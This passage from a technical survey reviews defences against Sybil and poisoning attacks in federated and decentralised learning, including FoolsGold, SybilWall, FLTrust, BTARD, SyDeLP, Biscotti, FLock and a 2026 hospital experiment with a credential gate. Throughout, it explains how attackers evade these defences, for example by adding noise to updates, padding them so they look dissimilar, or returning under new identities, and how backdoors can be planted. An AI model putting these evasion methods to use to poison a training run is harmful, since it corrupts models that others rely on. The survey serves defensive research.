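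Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.98 to each other. Honest participant A holds the images that the Sybils are mislabelling and has a similarity of 0.5 to both, while honest participant B has a similarity of 0.1 to everyone. Without pardoning, A would get a weight of 0.72. Pardoning lowers A's similarity to the Sybils from 0.5 to 0.26, which is enough for A to get full weight. B also gets full weight, and the Sybils get none.

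Step 5 matters because many small weights add up. Before that step, each Sybil in the example has a weight of about 0.02, so 990 of them would count as much as about 20 honest participants. Fung and colleagues tested an attack by 990 Sybils against ten honest participants. FoolsGold stopped it with step 5 but not without it. Removing the running totals let through five Sybils with noisy updates. Without pardoning, the model made more errors on the targeted classes, because FoolsGold gave honest participants less weight.

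### Tests with ordinary and informed attackers

FoolsGold withstood up to nine Sybils in the same test in which the robust rules failed, where each honest participant held one digit. That set-up suits FoolsGold because the honest updates are very different from one another. But Fung and colleagues also varied how much the participants' data overlapped, up to everyone holding a random sample of all classes. At every level of overlap, five Sybils succeeded on less than 1% of the targeted images, for both handwritten digits and faces.

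FoolsGold does worst against a single attacker, whose updates resemble no one else's. In one test on network traffic, it also reduced the weight of an honest participant whose updates resembled a lone attacker's. Fung and colleagues suggest adding Multi-Krum, set to expect one hostile participant. In their test, the combination stopped simultaneous attacks by five Sybils and a separate lone attacker, while each method alone missed one of the two attacks.

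An adversary who knows how FoolsGold works can make its Sybils' updates look different from each other without weakening the attack. Suppose a model has two parameters, only the first of which matters, and two Sybils each want to move it by 1. If they send $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$, their cosine similarity is −0.8, but the updates still add up to $(2, 0)$. Fung and colleagues respond by comparing only the parameters that most influence the model's output. On MNIST, the attack succeeded when the server compared all parameters and failed when it compared fewer than the top 10%. At 1%, accuracy began to fall because honest participants' updates started to look alike too.

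This filter is easy to apply on MNIST because large parts of the images are always black, so the parameters for those areas are irrelevant. It is much harder to tell which parameters matter in deep networks, so for these Fung and colleagues compare only the last layer.

Sybils can also compute their own similarity and send a harmful update only when that similarity is below a threshold. FoolsGold caught them when the threshold was above 0.27. With a threshold of 0.01 they could escape, but the adversary then needed at least ten Sybils for each honest participant who held the targeted data. Under plain averaging, slightly more than one would be enough. So even when it fails, FoolsGold may raise the number of identities an attack needs by about a factor of ten, which helps only if identities take money or effort to create.

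FoolsGold also has to compare every pair of participants. That took less than 1.5 seconds with 50 participants, who form 1,225 pairs, but 10,000 participants would form about 50 million.

### Similarity as a sign of honesty

Krum, by contrast, favours similar updates, on the theory that honest participants agree with each other. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) notes that defences against Byzantine participants usually treat similar updates as benign, while defences against Sybils treat them as possible collusion.

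Whether similar updates suggest honesty or an attack depends on the participants' data. If ten hospitals have much the same patients, their honest updates will cluster, and Krum's theory is reasonable. If each hospital treats different diseases, honest updates will scatter, and a group of sybils sending nearly identical updates will stand out. An operator who can't see the data may not know which case applies.

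PRODIGY uses both signals. Let $\delta_{k,i}$ be the squared distance from participant $k$'s update to its $i$-th nearest neighbour. Let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the mean and standard deviation of a group made up of $k$'s update and its $f-1$ nearest neighbours. Each participant gets a score for proximity and a score for dissimilarity:

$$s_p(k) = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=f}^{n-f-1} \delta_{k,i}}, \qquad s_d(k) = \frac{\sigma_k}{\lVert \mu_k \rVert}$$

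The server multiplies the two, gives no weight to the $f$ participants with the lowest products, and averages the other updates, weighting each by its product.

With ten participants and $f = 3$, the proximity score uses only the third to the sixth nearest neighbours, so three colluding participants gain nothing by being close to each other. If they send identical updates, their standard deviation is zero, and so is their total score. An update far from all the others gets a low proximity score, so outliers lose weight as well as clones.

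Ergisi and colleagues tested image classifiers with 10 to 100 participants, 10% to 30% of them hostile. They report that PRODIGY kept working in several settings where other robust rules failed. But the operator has to supply $f$, which must be below half of all identities. PRODIGY addresses clones within a minority, and it wasn't designed for an adversary who can create enough identities to form a majority.

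### SybilWall, for training without a server

Without a server, each participant sees only its neighbours' models. An adversary could give every honest participant exactly one Sybil neighbour. No honest participant would then see two similar models, and FoolsGold would have nothing to detect.

SybilWall, which Werthenbach and Pouwelse presented in a 2023 master's thesis, gives participants more to compare. In each round, a participant sends every neighbour the running total of its own models, plus the running total of one other participant, picked at random from those it has received. The pick favours totals from nearby, and by default a total that has travelled one step further is 45% as likely to be picked. The receiver uses the forwarded totals only for comparison, not for training. If a neighbour's total closely matches one from elsewhere in the network, the receiver gives that neighbour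 less weight.

The originator signs each total before anyone passes it on. Without signatures, an adversary could alter two honest participants' totals to look alike, and their neighbours would then ignore both participants. The signatures protect the evidence that participants use to judge whether two identities belong to different people, although they can't show this on their own.

Werthenbach and Pouwelse let the adversary create any number of Sybils and attach them to whichever honest participants it likes. Their other assumptions are more restrictive:

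- Each identity sends the same model to all its neighbours.
- Sybils' models resemble each other more than honest models do.
- Additional Sybils don't give the adversary additional computing power.
- Every participant has a limited number of neighbours, at least one of whom is honest.

The assumption about computing power makes the assumption about resemblance plausible. Without a server, participants start each round from different models, so Sybils in different parts of the network would end up with different models if each trained its own. An adversary with only enough computing power to train one model has to give every Sybil a copy of it. Werthenbach and Pouwelse mention click farms as adversaries that could train more. SybilWall is therefore aimed at one machine posing as many participants, and an operation with many real devices falls outside its assumptions.

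The simulations had 99 honest participants with up to eight neighbours each. On clothing images, SybilWall was the only method consistently among the best, though it didn't always come first. When honest participants had four Sybil neighbours on average, most other methods failed, but FoolsGold also withstood the attack because each participant could then compare updates from several Sybils.

On MNIST, attacks became less successful as the adversary added Sybils, because SybilWall had more copies to match. An adversary therefore does better with few Sybils, and a lone attacker evades the defence. Backdoors, which are hidden patterns that trigger an answer of the attacker's choice, also kept getting more effective during training runs of 1,450 rounds. Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest that participants stop training once accuracy levels off. Combining SybilWall with the median also limited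 backdoors, but reduced accuracy.

### FLTrust and its trusted examples

In FLTrust, the server keeps a small set of examples known to be clean and trains on them in every round to produce its own update. It then scores each participant's update by how closely it matches the direction of the server's update, and weights the updates by these scores.

The comparison doesn't involve other participants, so adding more Sybils doesn't raise any one Sybil's score. But their weights add up, so 50 Sybils that each score 0.1 have as much total weight as ten honest participants who each score 0.5.

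The trusted examples must represent what the model should learn. If the server's set contains no cases of a rare disease, an honest update from a hospital that specialises in it may look unrelated to the server's own update and receive less weight. A more basic objection, from Tertulino and colleagues, is that in healthcare the server would need representative clinical data, which hospitals use federated learning to avoid handing over. In other fields, the operator may be able to collect or buy a few hundred examples.

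It's also unclear how well FLTrust resists a strong attack, because the original test of PoisonedFL against it and the 2026 retest found different amounts of damage.

### The 2026 hospital experiment

Tertulino and colleagues compared several of these defences with an identity check. They divided 546,028 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a research database of one hospital system's records, among ten simulated hospitals. The division was deliberately uneven. In one version, the hospitals had from 8,653 to 105,576 admissions and death rates from 0.1% to 10.5%. The model estimated the risk of death in hospital from seven facts about the admission, such as the patient's age and number of diagnoses.

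Training lasted 50 rounds. From round 10, either 2, 5, 10 or 15 Sybils took part, which made them 17%, 33%, 50% or 60% of all participants. They behaved in one of three ways:

- Identical Sybils all sent the same random vector.
- Varied Sybils each added their own random noise to a common vector.
- Label-flipping Sybils trained on 5,000 real records in which deaths and survivals had been swapped. This assumes that the adversary can get hold of such records.

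The identity check filters updates before the aggregation rule combines them. An issuer, such as a licensing board, examines a hospital's documents and signs a credential that ties the hospital's key to an expiry date. A program on the shared ledger then accepts update fingerprints only from keys with a valid credential, and the server discards all other updates. Anyone could copy a hospital's credential from the public ledger and resubmit it after the issuer had revoked it, so the program accepts only credentials issued after the latest revocation. In the training runs, Tertulino and colleagues used a simpler version, in which the issuer itself adds approved keys to a list.

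The experiments measured the model by its AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUC far below that means the model tends to assign higher risk to survivors. The table shows the average AUC after round 50. Insiders are real hospitals that have valid credentials but swap deaths and survivals in their own data. A dash marks a combination without a separate run.

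| Attack | Median alone | FoolsGold | Gate, then average | Gate, then median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.893 | 0.889 | 0.874 | – |
| 5 identical Sybils (33%) | 0.892 | 0.888 | 0.873 | 0.893 |
| 10 identical Sybils (50%) | 0.500 | 0.888 | 0.873 | 0.893 |
| 5 varied Sybils (33%) | no loss | 0.464 | – | – |
| 5 label-flipping Sybils (33%) | 0.883 | 0.893 | 0.872 | – |
| 10 label-flipping Sybils (50%) | 0.186 | 0.892 | 0.873 | – |
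| 1 insider | – | – | 0.746 | 0.894 |
| 2 insiders | – | – | 0.411 | 0.893 |

With no defence, five identical Sybils brought the plain average down to 0.568. A hospital that trained only on its own data reached 0.852 on average, so it would have been much better off staying out of an undefended federation.

The median did slightly better than the gate when Sybils made up a third of participants. Sybils didn't cause this gap, since the gate was followed by a plain average, which had an AUC of 0.874 even without an attack. Tertulino and colleagues attribute the gap to the average drifting over many rounds. In a separate test without attackers, the average reached 0.889 when they stopped training at the best round. When Sybils made up half or more of participants, the median failed. The gate only controls which participants are counted, but that was enough to keep its AUC at 0.870 with 15 varied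 Sybils and 0.869 with 15 that flipped labels.

### Why FoolsGold both held and failed

FoolsGold gave identical Sybils no weight, even when they were 60% of participants. It also resisted label flipping, because Sybils that start from the same model and pursue the same inverted goal send similar updates. The combined weight of these Sybils always stayed below 4% of the total.

The result reversed when the Sybils' updates varied. If each Sybil adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a common vector whose entries have standard deviation 1, the expected similarity between two Sybils is about $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. For $\sigma = 1$ that is 0.5. Honest hospitals were more similar to each other than that because they were all learning from the same kind of records. If their similarity were 0.9, step 4 would give honest hospitals a weight of 0.1 and Sybils 0.5, or 0.2 and 1 after dividing by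 the largest. Step 5 would then turn the 0.2 into 0. Something like this happened in the experiment, where the five Sybils' share of the weight rose from about a third to all of it within 16 rounds.

The amount of noise decides which defences fail. The table gives the AUC with ten Sybils.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Similarity between Sybils | Median | Krum | FoolsGold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | below 0.5 | 0.888 |
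| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.500 | 0.896 | 0.893 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.792 | 0.897 | failed |

No single level of noise defeated all three defences, so the adversary would have to know or guess which one it faced. Krum's good results when half the participants were Sybils depend on the type of attack. The random vectors are so long that even a little noise puts the Sybils far apart, and Krum then selects from the honest cluster. Label-flipping Sybils, whose updates are of ordinary size, brought Krum down to 0.113 at the same share.

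The test was also somewhat unfair to FoolsGold. Tertulino and colleagues left out the filter for important parameters, which Fung and colleagues had added to deal with noise. The filter might not have helped much, though, because it counters noise in unimportant parameters, and here the noise was in all of them. More importantly, Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold for Sybils with a specific goal, which can't add noise to every parameter without hindering their own attack, while Sybils meant only to ruin the model can send almost anything.

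### What the gate's success rests on

The gate rejected all 15,785 fingerprints that Sybils submitted during training. This was expected, because the Sybils had no credentials and the program rejects anyone without one. Tertulino and colleagues prove that the gate excludes Sybils if the issuer is honest and keeps its signing key safe, the cryptography is sound, the ledger works, and the server follows the rules. The experiment confirms that their software does what the proof describes. It doesn't show how hard it is to get a credential under false pretences, because no simulated adversary tried.

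If an issuer certified ten fictitious hospitals, Sybils would again make up 50% of the federation and the median would fail. The adversary might not need to deceive the issuer ten times, because corrupting it once or stealing its signing key could produce any number of credentials. The ledger would at least record them publicly, so other members could notice that the federation had suddenly doubled in size.

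The gate doesn't keep out insiders. Tertulino and colleagues tested two, the largest hospitals, which count the most in an average weighted by data. With both hostile, the gate followed by the average gave AUCs of 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204 in three runs. With the median instead of the average, the AUC stayed at 0.893. These runs had no Sybils, so the gate admitted everyone and the median would have done equally well without it. The gate keeps the number of identities tied to the number of hospitals, and the median can then cope with a few hostile hospitals. Tertulino and colleagues didn't test larger groups of insiders or insiders that lie about how much data they have.

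The simulation is also small. Its model has 4,225 parameters, whereas even the image classifiers in the PRODIGY tests have more than a million. The ten hospitals are statistical slices of one hospital system, so they share its record-keeping habits and probably resemble each other more than real hospitals would. Greater similarity helps the median and hurts FoolsGold, which fails when honest participants are too alike, but it doesn't affect whether the gate rejects an unknown key. Each result comes from only three to five runs, so small differences in the tables mean little, but a fall from 0.89 to 0.19 is too large to be chance.

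### What the gate costs

Recording a fingerprint added about 1% to training time when the ledger ran on the same machine. Public ledgers also charge fees. At the rates Tertulino and colleagues assume, a round with ten hospitals costs about $28 on the main Ethereum network and about 14 cents on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Confirmation took about 11 seconds on Ethereum's test network and about one second on Arbitrum's, while a hospital took five seconds to train its part of a round. Larger models don't increase the fees or confirmation times, because a fingerprint always has the same length.

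The hospitals could avoid nearly all of this overhead by having the issuer sign ordinary digital certificates and the server check them, which would exclude Sybils just as well. The ledger adds a record that doesn't depend on the server's operator, so any hospital can check which updates the operator should have used. Tertulino and colleagues conclude that certificates are the simpler choice if the hospitals trust one operator.

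The adversary pays none of these costs. The program rejects a Sybil before the Sybil has to pay a fee, so failed attempts are free. The study doesn't measure what it would cost to get past the issuer.

### When the server can't see the updates

FoolsGold, FLTrust and the robust rules all require access to individual updates. This conflicts with secure aggregation, which hides those updates because they can reveal a good deal about the data behind them. Deshmukh (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, describes the usual method, in which each pair of participants agrees on a secret number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the secrets cancel out when the server adds up all the updates.

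Suppose Hospitals 1, 2 and 3 want to send 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Hospitals 1 and 2 share the secret 40, Hospitals 1 and 3 share −15, and Hospitals 2 and 3 share 7.

| Hospital | Real update | Mask | What the server receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 40 − 15 = 25 | 25.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −40 + 7 = −33 | −32.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 15 − 7 = 8 | 8.8 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

With secure aggregation, the server receives masked updates and can compute their sum, which is all it needs for an average. But the median of the masked values, 8.8 in this example, is meaningless. Two Sybils that send the same update would also look unrelated, because their masks would differ. Fung and colleagues therefore have to assume that the operator doesn't use secure aggregation. SybilWall gives up even more privacy, since it sends participants' model totals to strangers elsewhere in the network.

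A system called RoFL gives the server a little control over hidden updates by requiring each participant to attach a cryptographic proof that its update is no longer than a set limit. The server can check the proof without seeing the update. This stops one participant from overwhelming the sum with a huge update, but it doesn't stop many Sybils from shifting the sum together with updates that are each within the limit. Deshmukh notes that such limits work less well against an adversary who controls many participants, and proposes two Sybil attacks on RoFL, but leaves their implementation to future work, so the damage they would do hasn't been measured.

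An identity check doesn't have this problem, because it verifies who sent an update, not what the update contains. Tertulino and colleagues list secure aggregation among the protections that hospitals could add to their gate. In their prototype, the server compares each update with its fingerprint, so hospitals would probably have to fingerprint the masked version. The median is harder to keep, since it requires the individual values. Without it, the hospitals would be left with the gate and a plain average, the combination that fell to 0.411 with two hostile insiders.

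## Protocols that make influence cost computing power or money

A licensing board could tell the hospitals in the previous experiment apart, but a training run open to volunteers has no such board. If nobody can count the participants reliably, a system can instead measure a resource that an adversary can't copy for free, such as computing power or money, and tie influence to it. The adversary can still register a thousand names, but they all have to share its resources.

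Douceur's puzzles and storage tests followed the same idea. In training, computing gradients can serve as the test, because participants have to do it anyway. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, by Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, turns this into a protocol called BTARD (Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce). The core protocol trains a model with a fixed list of participants, and an additional rule lets newcomers join.

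### One round of BTARD

BTARD has no server. All participants can read the whole training dataset, and each of them combines one slice of the gradient on behalf of everyone. With 16 participants, participant 3 collects the third sixteenth of every gradient and sends the combined slice to the others, so no machine has to receive 16 full gradients. Participants declare a public key when they join and sign everything they broadcast. A round goes as follows:

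1. Each participant computes a gradient on a batch of examples. A public random seed, different for each participant, determines the batch, so anyone can find out which examples a participant should have used.
2. The participant cuts its gradient into slices, broadcasts a signed hash of each slice, and sends the slices to the participants who will combine them.
3. Each participant checks the slices it receives against the hashes, combines them with a rule that limits outliers, broadcasts a signed hash of the result and sends the result to everyone.
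4. The participants generate a random number together. Each one chooses a random string and broadcasts its hash, and they reveal the strings only when all the hashes have arrived. Nobody can change a string after seeing the others.
5. The random number sets a test of the combined slices. It also picks a few validators and gives each of them a participant to check.
6. Each validator recomputes that participant's gradient instead of computing one of its own for the next round. If the hashes don't match, it broadcasts an accusation.
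7. Everyone recomputes the disputed gradient. If the accusation is right, they ban the accused participant, and if it is wrong, they ban the accuser.

The combining rule in step 3, CenteredClip, starts from an estimate $v$ and repeatedly moves it towards the updates, but cuts each difference to a maximum length $\tau$:

$$v \;\leftarrow\; v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (V_i - v)\,\min\left\{1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert V_i - v\rVert}\right\}$$

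In the earlier example of seven honest values around 1.0 and three hostile values of 100, the mean is 30.7. The rule settles at 1.43 with $\tau = 1$ and at 5.29 with $\tau = 10$. A very large $\tau$ gives the mean, and a very small one gives the geometric median.

A hostile participant could also ignore the rule and send out a false result for its slice. The check against this relies on the clipped differences adding up to zero once CenteredClip has converged. The random number from step 4 defines a random direction, and each participant broadcasts a single number, the component of its clipped difference in that direction. If these numbers don't add up to zero, someone has cheated. The participant who combined the slice can't tailor its result to this test, because it had to publish the hash of its result before anyone knew the direction.

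Clipping limits the damage in one round, and the random checks limit how long an attack can last. Hostile validators can let other attackers pass, but they can't choose whom they check. Suppose seven of 16 participants attack in every round and there is one validator. The chance that an honest validator checks an attacker is $\frac{7}{16}\cdot\frac{9}{15}$, or about 26% per round. This chance falls as attackers are removed, and the last of the seven is removed after about 37 rounds on average.

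### Signatures as evidence for a ban

Participants can detect a wrong hash by recomputing the gradient, but this doesn't show who sent the hash. Without signatures, an adversary could broadcast a wrong hash in an honest participant's name, and the others would ban the honest participant after recomputing the gradient. An attacker who had been caught could also claim that someone else had sent the hash, and the others couldn't tell whether such a claim was true.

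A signature ties each hash to one key. Participants ignore messages with invalid signatures and ban any key that signs two conflicting hashes for the same round. Every ban follows from signed broadcasts and a calculation that anyone can repeat, so honest participants reach the same verdict without a vote. The calculation must give exactly the same result on every honest machine, because even a tiny difference would change the hash.

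Some violations leave no evidence. For example, if participant 4 never sends participant 9 its slice, participant 9 can't prove that nothing arrived. BTARD therefore lets any participant remove any other without proof, but the participant who does this is removed too. If one of seven hostile participants removes one of nine honest ones, the hostile share falls from 7 in 16 to 6 in 14. But if the adversary could replace its lost identities without spending computing power or money, it could remove all nine honest participants using nine disposable identities with valid signatures.

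### The joining rule

The rule for newcomers makes identities expensive to replace. A new identity starts with an empty public record and receives a batch in every round like everyone else. It computes the gradient, signs the hash and adds it to its record. The others use its gradients only to check them and leave them out of the model. It can't combine slices or act as a validator either. (The rule doesn't mention mutual removal, which newcomers would also have to do without.)

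An identity becomes trusted, and its updates start to count, once randomly chosen validators have approved $T$ of its gradients. It must keep reporting a hash in every round, and the protocol bans it for one missing or wrong hash. This addresses Douceur's objection to tests at different times, because the test continues for as long as the identity takes part. The adversary also can't use one gradient for several identities, because each identity has its own batch.

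The number of identities on probation can be at most half the number of trusted ones. All others wait in a queue.

Suppose a run has ten identical computers. Eight belong to honest, trusted participants and two belong to an adversary, which therefore has 20% of the computing power. Let $T$ be 10. If the adversary runs ten identities, it can compute only a fifth of the gradients required of them and has to submit made-up hashes for the rest. Each identity then passes a given check with probability 0.2, and ten checks with probability $0.2^{10}$. The table ignores the limit on newcomers.

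| Adversary's identities | Share if every identity counts | Gradients each can compute | Chance of passing ten checks | Expected trusted identities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20% | all | certain | 2 |
| 10 | 56% | 20% | 1 in 10 million | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.2% | 1 in $10^{27}$ | practically 0 |

The adversary does best with one identity for each computer. Gorbunov and colleagues show this for a single computer that works for one identity with probability $p$ and for a second with probability $1-p$. The expected number of trusted identities is $p^T + (1-p)^T$, which for $T > 1$ is highest when $p$ is 0 or 1.

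With eight trusted participants, only four newcomers can be on probation at once. If the adversary divides its two computers among four identities, each has about a one in 1,000 chance of passing. The adversary's other 996 identities wait in the queue. Even if the adversary lets them all fail, honest newcomers who arrive later have to wait behind them.

The adversary can support slightly more identities than its computing power should allow, because a hostile validator can approve its target without recomputing anything. With 16 participants and two validators, each participant validates in about one round out of eight, so seven hostile computers could support almost eight identities. The hostile share of computing power therefore has to stay somewhat below half.

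The analysis also assumes identical computers, which matters more. Suppose one unit of computing power is what the run requires for each identity, and each of the eight honest participants has ten units but uses only one identity. Together they have 80 units. An adversary with 20 units has 20% of the total computing power, but it can support 20 identities against their eight. The rule limits the adversary's share of identities to its share of computing power only if honest participants have about as much computing power per identity as the run requires.

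### Banned participants who return under new names

A banned adversary can generate a new key and apply again. The joining rule doesn't try to recognise it, but makes it serve another probation. On average this takes

$$T\cdot\frac{n}{k(1-\delta)}$$

rounds, where $n$ is the number of participants, $k$ is the number of validators per round and $\delta$ is the hostile share. In the example, with one validator, that is 125 rounds of honest work that add nothing to the model.

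Gorbunov and colleagues suggest making the probation $T$ long enough for the model to recover from one attack and make some progress before the same adversary can return. In their experiments, a probation of 10% of the training time was more than three times as long as the slowest recovery. In a run of 25,000 steps, this would be 2,500 steps, so an adversary that attacked as soon as it was trusted could attack about ten times. When about 20% of participants were hostile, the model recovered within 1% of the training time, but a probation that short would allow far more attacks.

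A patient adversary can therefore keep attacking for as long as training lasts. This matters for the convergence proofs, which assume that bans are permanent.

### What the proofs and experiments cover

The proofs assume that participants can be removed but not added, and that fewer than half are hostile. Each attack has some chance of leading to a permanent ban, so the expected number of attacks is finite. Let $\varepsilon$ be the gradient size at which training may stop. For non-convex losses, random variation between batches makes the number of steps needed without attackers grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^4$. Hostile participants add a term that grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, they account for a negligible share of the total steps.

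This result doesn't extend to adversaries who return. Gorbunov and colleagues call their joining rule a heuristic and say they have rigorous guarantees only for Byzantine attacks by a fixed group. The calculation about splitting computing power gives the number of identities an adversary can expect to get accepted, but not how well the model trains while some of them come and go.

In the main experiment, 16 participants trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Seven of them were hostile. They behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked in every step until the others had banned them, which usually took fewer than 150 steps. The experiment tested six kinds of attack, including reversed gradients, swapped labels and collusion to stay within the normal spread of honest updates. With strong clipping and one validator, the model recovered from every attack except collusion. With two validators,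 it recovered its earlier accuracy every time. The median and two other robust aggregation rules, each run on a trusted server, failed against most of the attacks.

The protection had fairly small drawbacks. Two validators out of 16 take up an eighth of the computing power. Without an attack, strong clipping reduced the final accuracy by 0.6%.

The protocol also worked for training a language model, ALBERT-large, when seven of 16 participants were attackers and when 31 of 64 were. In the larger test, the honest participants banned all 31 attackers within 100 to 150 steps, and training had returned to its original course after about 150 steps. Gorbunov and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each of two attacks at this size.

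None of these experiments tests the joining rule. Nobody joined after the start, served a probation, or returned after a ban. The experiments show that random checks can quickly remove a large hostile minority, which the joining rule relies on, but not whether the rule keeps that minority from growing.

### Proof-of-work with a discount

BTARD can check gradients only because everyone has the data. When participants train on private data, a protocol can require other work instead. Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie propose SyDeLP in *Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless Decentralized Learning* (2025). It requires a solved puzzle with every update. The puzzle takes a fixed number of sequential steps to solve, but the solution is quick to check. The puzzle includes the participant's public key and the hash of the latest block on a shared ledger, so an adversary can't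 use one solution for two identities or start work early.

Multi-Krum then decides which updates enter the average. Each time it accepts a participant's update, that participant's next puzzle gets easier, and each rejection makes it harder again, up to the original difficulty. After $\Phi$ more acceptances than rejections, the difficulty is the original one multiplied by

$$f(\Phi) = \left(\frac{T-\alpha}{T-1}\right)^{\Phi}$$

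where $T$ is now the number of rounds and $\alpha \ge 1$ sets the size of the discount.

The discount also helps an adversary that behaves honestly at first, since it can use the work it saves to add more identities. If it can solve $P$ full puzzles per round, it can have at most $\alpha P$ identities by the end. The operator has to keep this number at or below $\beta$, the number of hostile updates that Multi-Krum can handle. With 100 rounds and $\alpha = 2$, an honest participant's last puzzle takes 37% of the original work, and the whole run takes 63% of what it would without a discount. But an adversary that can solve 20 full puzzles per round can have 40 identities instead of 20. The proof also assumes a known limit on the adversary's computing power, which an open system can't verify.

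A participant with unusual data benefits less from the discount. If Multi-Krum keeps rejecting a hospital's updates because its patients differ from other participants' patients, the hospital pays the full price in every round and has no influence on the model.

Mosqueda González and colleagues tested the protocol on a text-message spam filter with 100 participants, 33 of them hostile, and Multi-Krum set to tolerate 40. It withstood more attacks than two earlier defences, including SybilWall. But when the attackers each trained their own model on swapped labels, all three defences failed, and the F1 score fell almost to zero. The experiment didn't use $\alpha$ because the number of attackers was fixed. Mosqueda González and colleagues left the worst-case Sybil attack and the ledger for future work. The results therefore mainly test Multi-Krum when a third of participants are hostile, and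 the effect of making participants spend resources to join remains untested here too.

### Influence by stake

A system can also tie influence to the stake each participant holds. If an identity's chance of selection is proportional to its stake, an adversary with 30% of the stake gets 30% of the places on average, whether it uses one identity or a thousand.

In *Biscotti* (Shayan, Fung and colleagues, 2018), participants earn stake by contributing useful updates or by helping to run the protocol. In each round, a lottery weighted by stake selects a committee, whose members run Multi-Krum on the updates. An update enters the model if a majority of the committee approves it. An adversary with 30% of the stake has a majority in about 22% of committees of three, but in fewer than 1% of committees of 26.

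Stake determines who sits on the committee, but Multi-Krum still counts each participant's update once, whatever their stake. Shayan and colleagues therefore have to assume that honest participants hold more than 70% of the stake and that the adversary controls no more than 30% of participants. A Sybil attack breaks the second assumption. They also rely on a trusted authority to distribute the first block of the ledger, which contains the participants' public keys and initial stakes.

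In tests by Shayan and colleagues, 30% of the participants mislabelled their data, and the model still reached about the same accuracy as without an attack. With committees of three, training took longer, although the honest share of the stake grew from 70% to 87% during the run. All participants began with the same stake, so the tests didn't cover an adversary with many identities but little stake. Shayan and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary can also earn stake honestly and then start to attack.

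FLock uses deposits of digital tokens, which participants can buy. As Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock*, describe it, both trainers and validators have to deposit tokens, and they can lose them for bad work. Validators score the trainers' models. If validator $j$ has deposited $s_j$ and gives model $i$ the score $r_{ji}$, the model's final score is

$$r_i = \frac{\sum_j r_{ji}\, s_j}{\sum_j s_j}$$

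A validator with 100 tokens has the same effect on this score as ten identities with ten tokens each, but the rewards may differ because they depend on the deposit raised to an adjustable power. If the power is 1, splitting the deposit makes no difference. If it is one half, the ten identities have a combined weight of $10\sqrt{10} \approx 32$, compared with $\sqrt{100} = 10$ for the single validator. An operator who lowers the power to help small participants therefore also rewards Sybils.

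Validators earn more when their scores are closer to the final score, which helps honest validators only while they hold most of the deposits. Suppose hostile validators with 60% of the deposits give a poisoned model 10 points, and honest validators with the other 40% give it 2. The final score, weighted by deposits, is 6.8. The hostile validators are off by 3.2 and the honest ones by 4.8, so the honest validators earn less per unit deposited.

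Cheng and colleagues, some of whom work for the company FLock.io, tested FLock on a language model with 72 billion parameters. One of eight participants tried to plant a backdoor. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time under three ordinary averaging methods and almost never under FLock. The comparison didn't include any robust rule, for which a single attacker in eight would be a mild test. The experiment had no Sybils, and the attacker didn't try to buy influence over the scores.

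### Deposits and an adversary's motives

Whether a deposit deters an adversary depends on the adversary's goal. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) sketches a proof that splitting into fake identities is never profitable if the deposit for each identity at least equals the basic reward for taking part. Suppose the reward and the deposit are both one token, and each identity check costs another 0.1. An adversary with ten identities then collects 10 tokens and pays 11.

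But this sketch treats the deposit as money spent. If honest participants get their deposits back, undetected Sybils do too, and the ten identities then collect ten tokens for a cost of one. The sketch also assumes that splitting an update leaves the rest of the reward unchanged. Each identity's share of the rest depends on the length of its update, so this holds only if all the pieces point the same way. In the FoolsGold example, the lengths of the two Sybil updates, $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$, add up to 6.3, but their sum has length 2.

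An adversary that wants to ruin the model or plant a backdoor may be willing to lose its deposit if it values the damage more. The same objection applies to Shayan and colleagues' argument that participants with a large stake have too much to lose by attacking.

### Objections to buying influence

The most obvious objection is that a wealthy attacker can buy influence instead of creating many identities. *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses* (2019) notes that proof-of-stake is secure only if the adversary holds a minority of the stake, and protocols based on computing power likewise assume that the adversary has a minority of the computing power. That assumption can be weak protection for a small training run. The first ALBERT-large test used 16 rented machines with one graphics card each for two or three days, so anyone who rented another 16 would have had half of the computing power.

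Requiring computing power is arguably still an improvement on free identities. An adversary in BTARD that needs a thousand additional graphics cards has to pay a great deal for them, and has to keep paying for as long as it wants influence. An attack also gets more expensive as more honest participants join. But the protection is strongest for large training runs with well-equipped participants, and a few volunteers with old computers get little from it.

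Honest participants also have to use energy and money constantly, even if nobody attacks. *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (2020) describes this as a significant drawback of such defences. The burden is greatest for participants with few resources. FLock excludes a clinic that can't afford the deposit. In BTARD, a volunteer whose internet connection fails for one round loses their place and has to go through probation again.

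Two protocols partly address the burden on honest participants. SyDeLP requires less from those with a good record, and in BTARD the work is useful once probation is over. A more ambitious aim is to make honest participants' spending grow more slowly than the adversary's, so that they spend little when there is no attack and the adversary spends the most during one. According to *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn*, earlier research had reduced honest participants' total spending in some cases, but not when membership changes quickly. Volunteers who join and leave during a training run create this difficulty.

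The last objection to BTARD is that it needs data everyone can see. A validator can't recompute a hospital's gradient without the hospital's patient records, and without that check, the signed hash proves only what the hospital sent. Public data also give all honest participants the same learning goal, which avoids the lasting error that differences between their data can cause. Both conditions are fairly easy to meet for a language model trained on public text. Hospitals could use SyDeLP or a system based on stake, but they would have to commit computing power or money to submit updates that nobody can recompute, and would still depend on a robust rule or validators' scores to judge those updates.

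## Admission checks in working systems and the price of a fake identity

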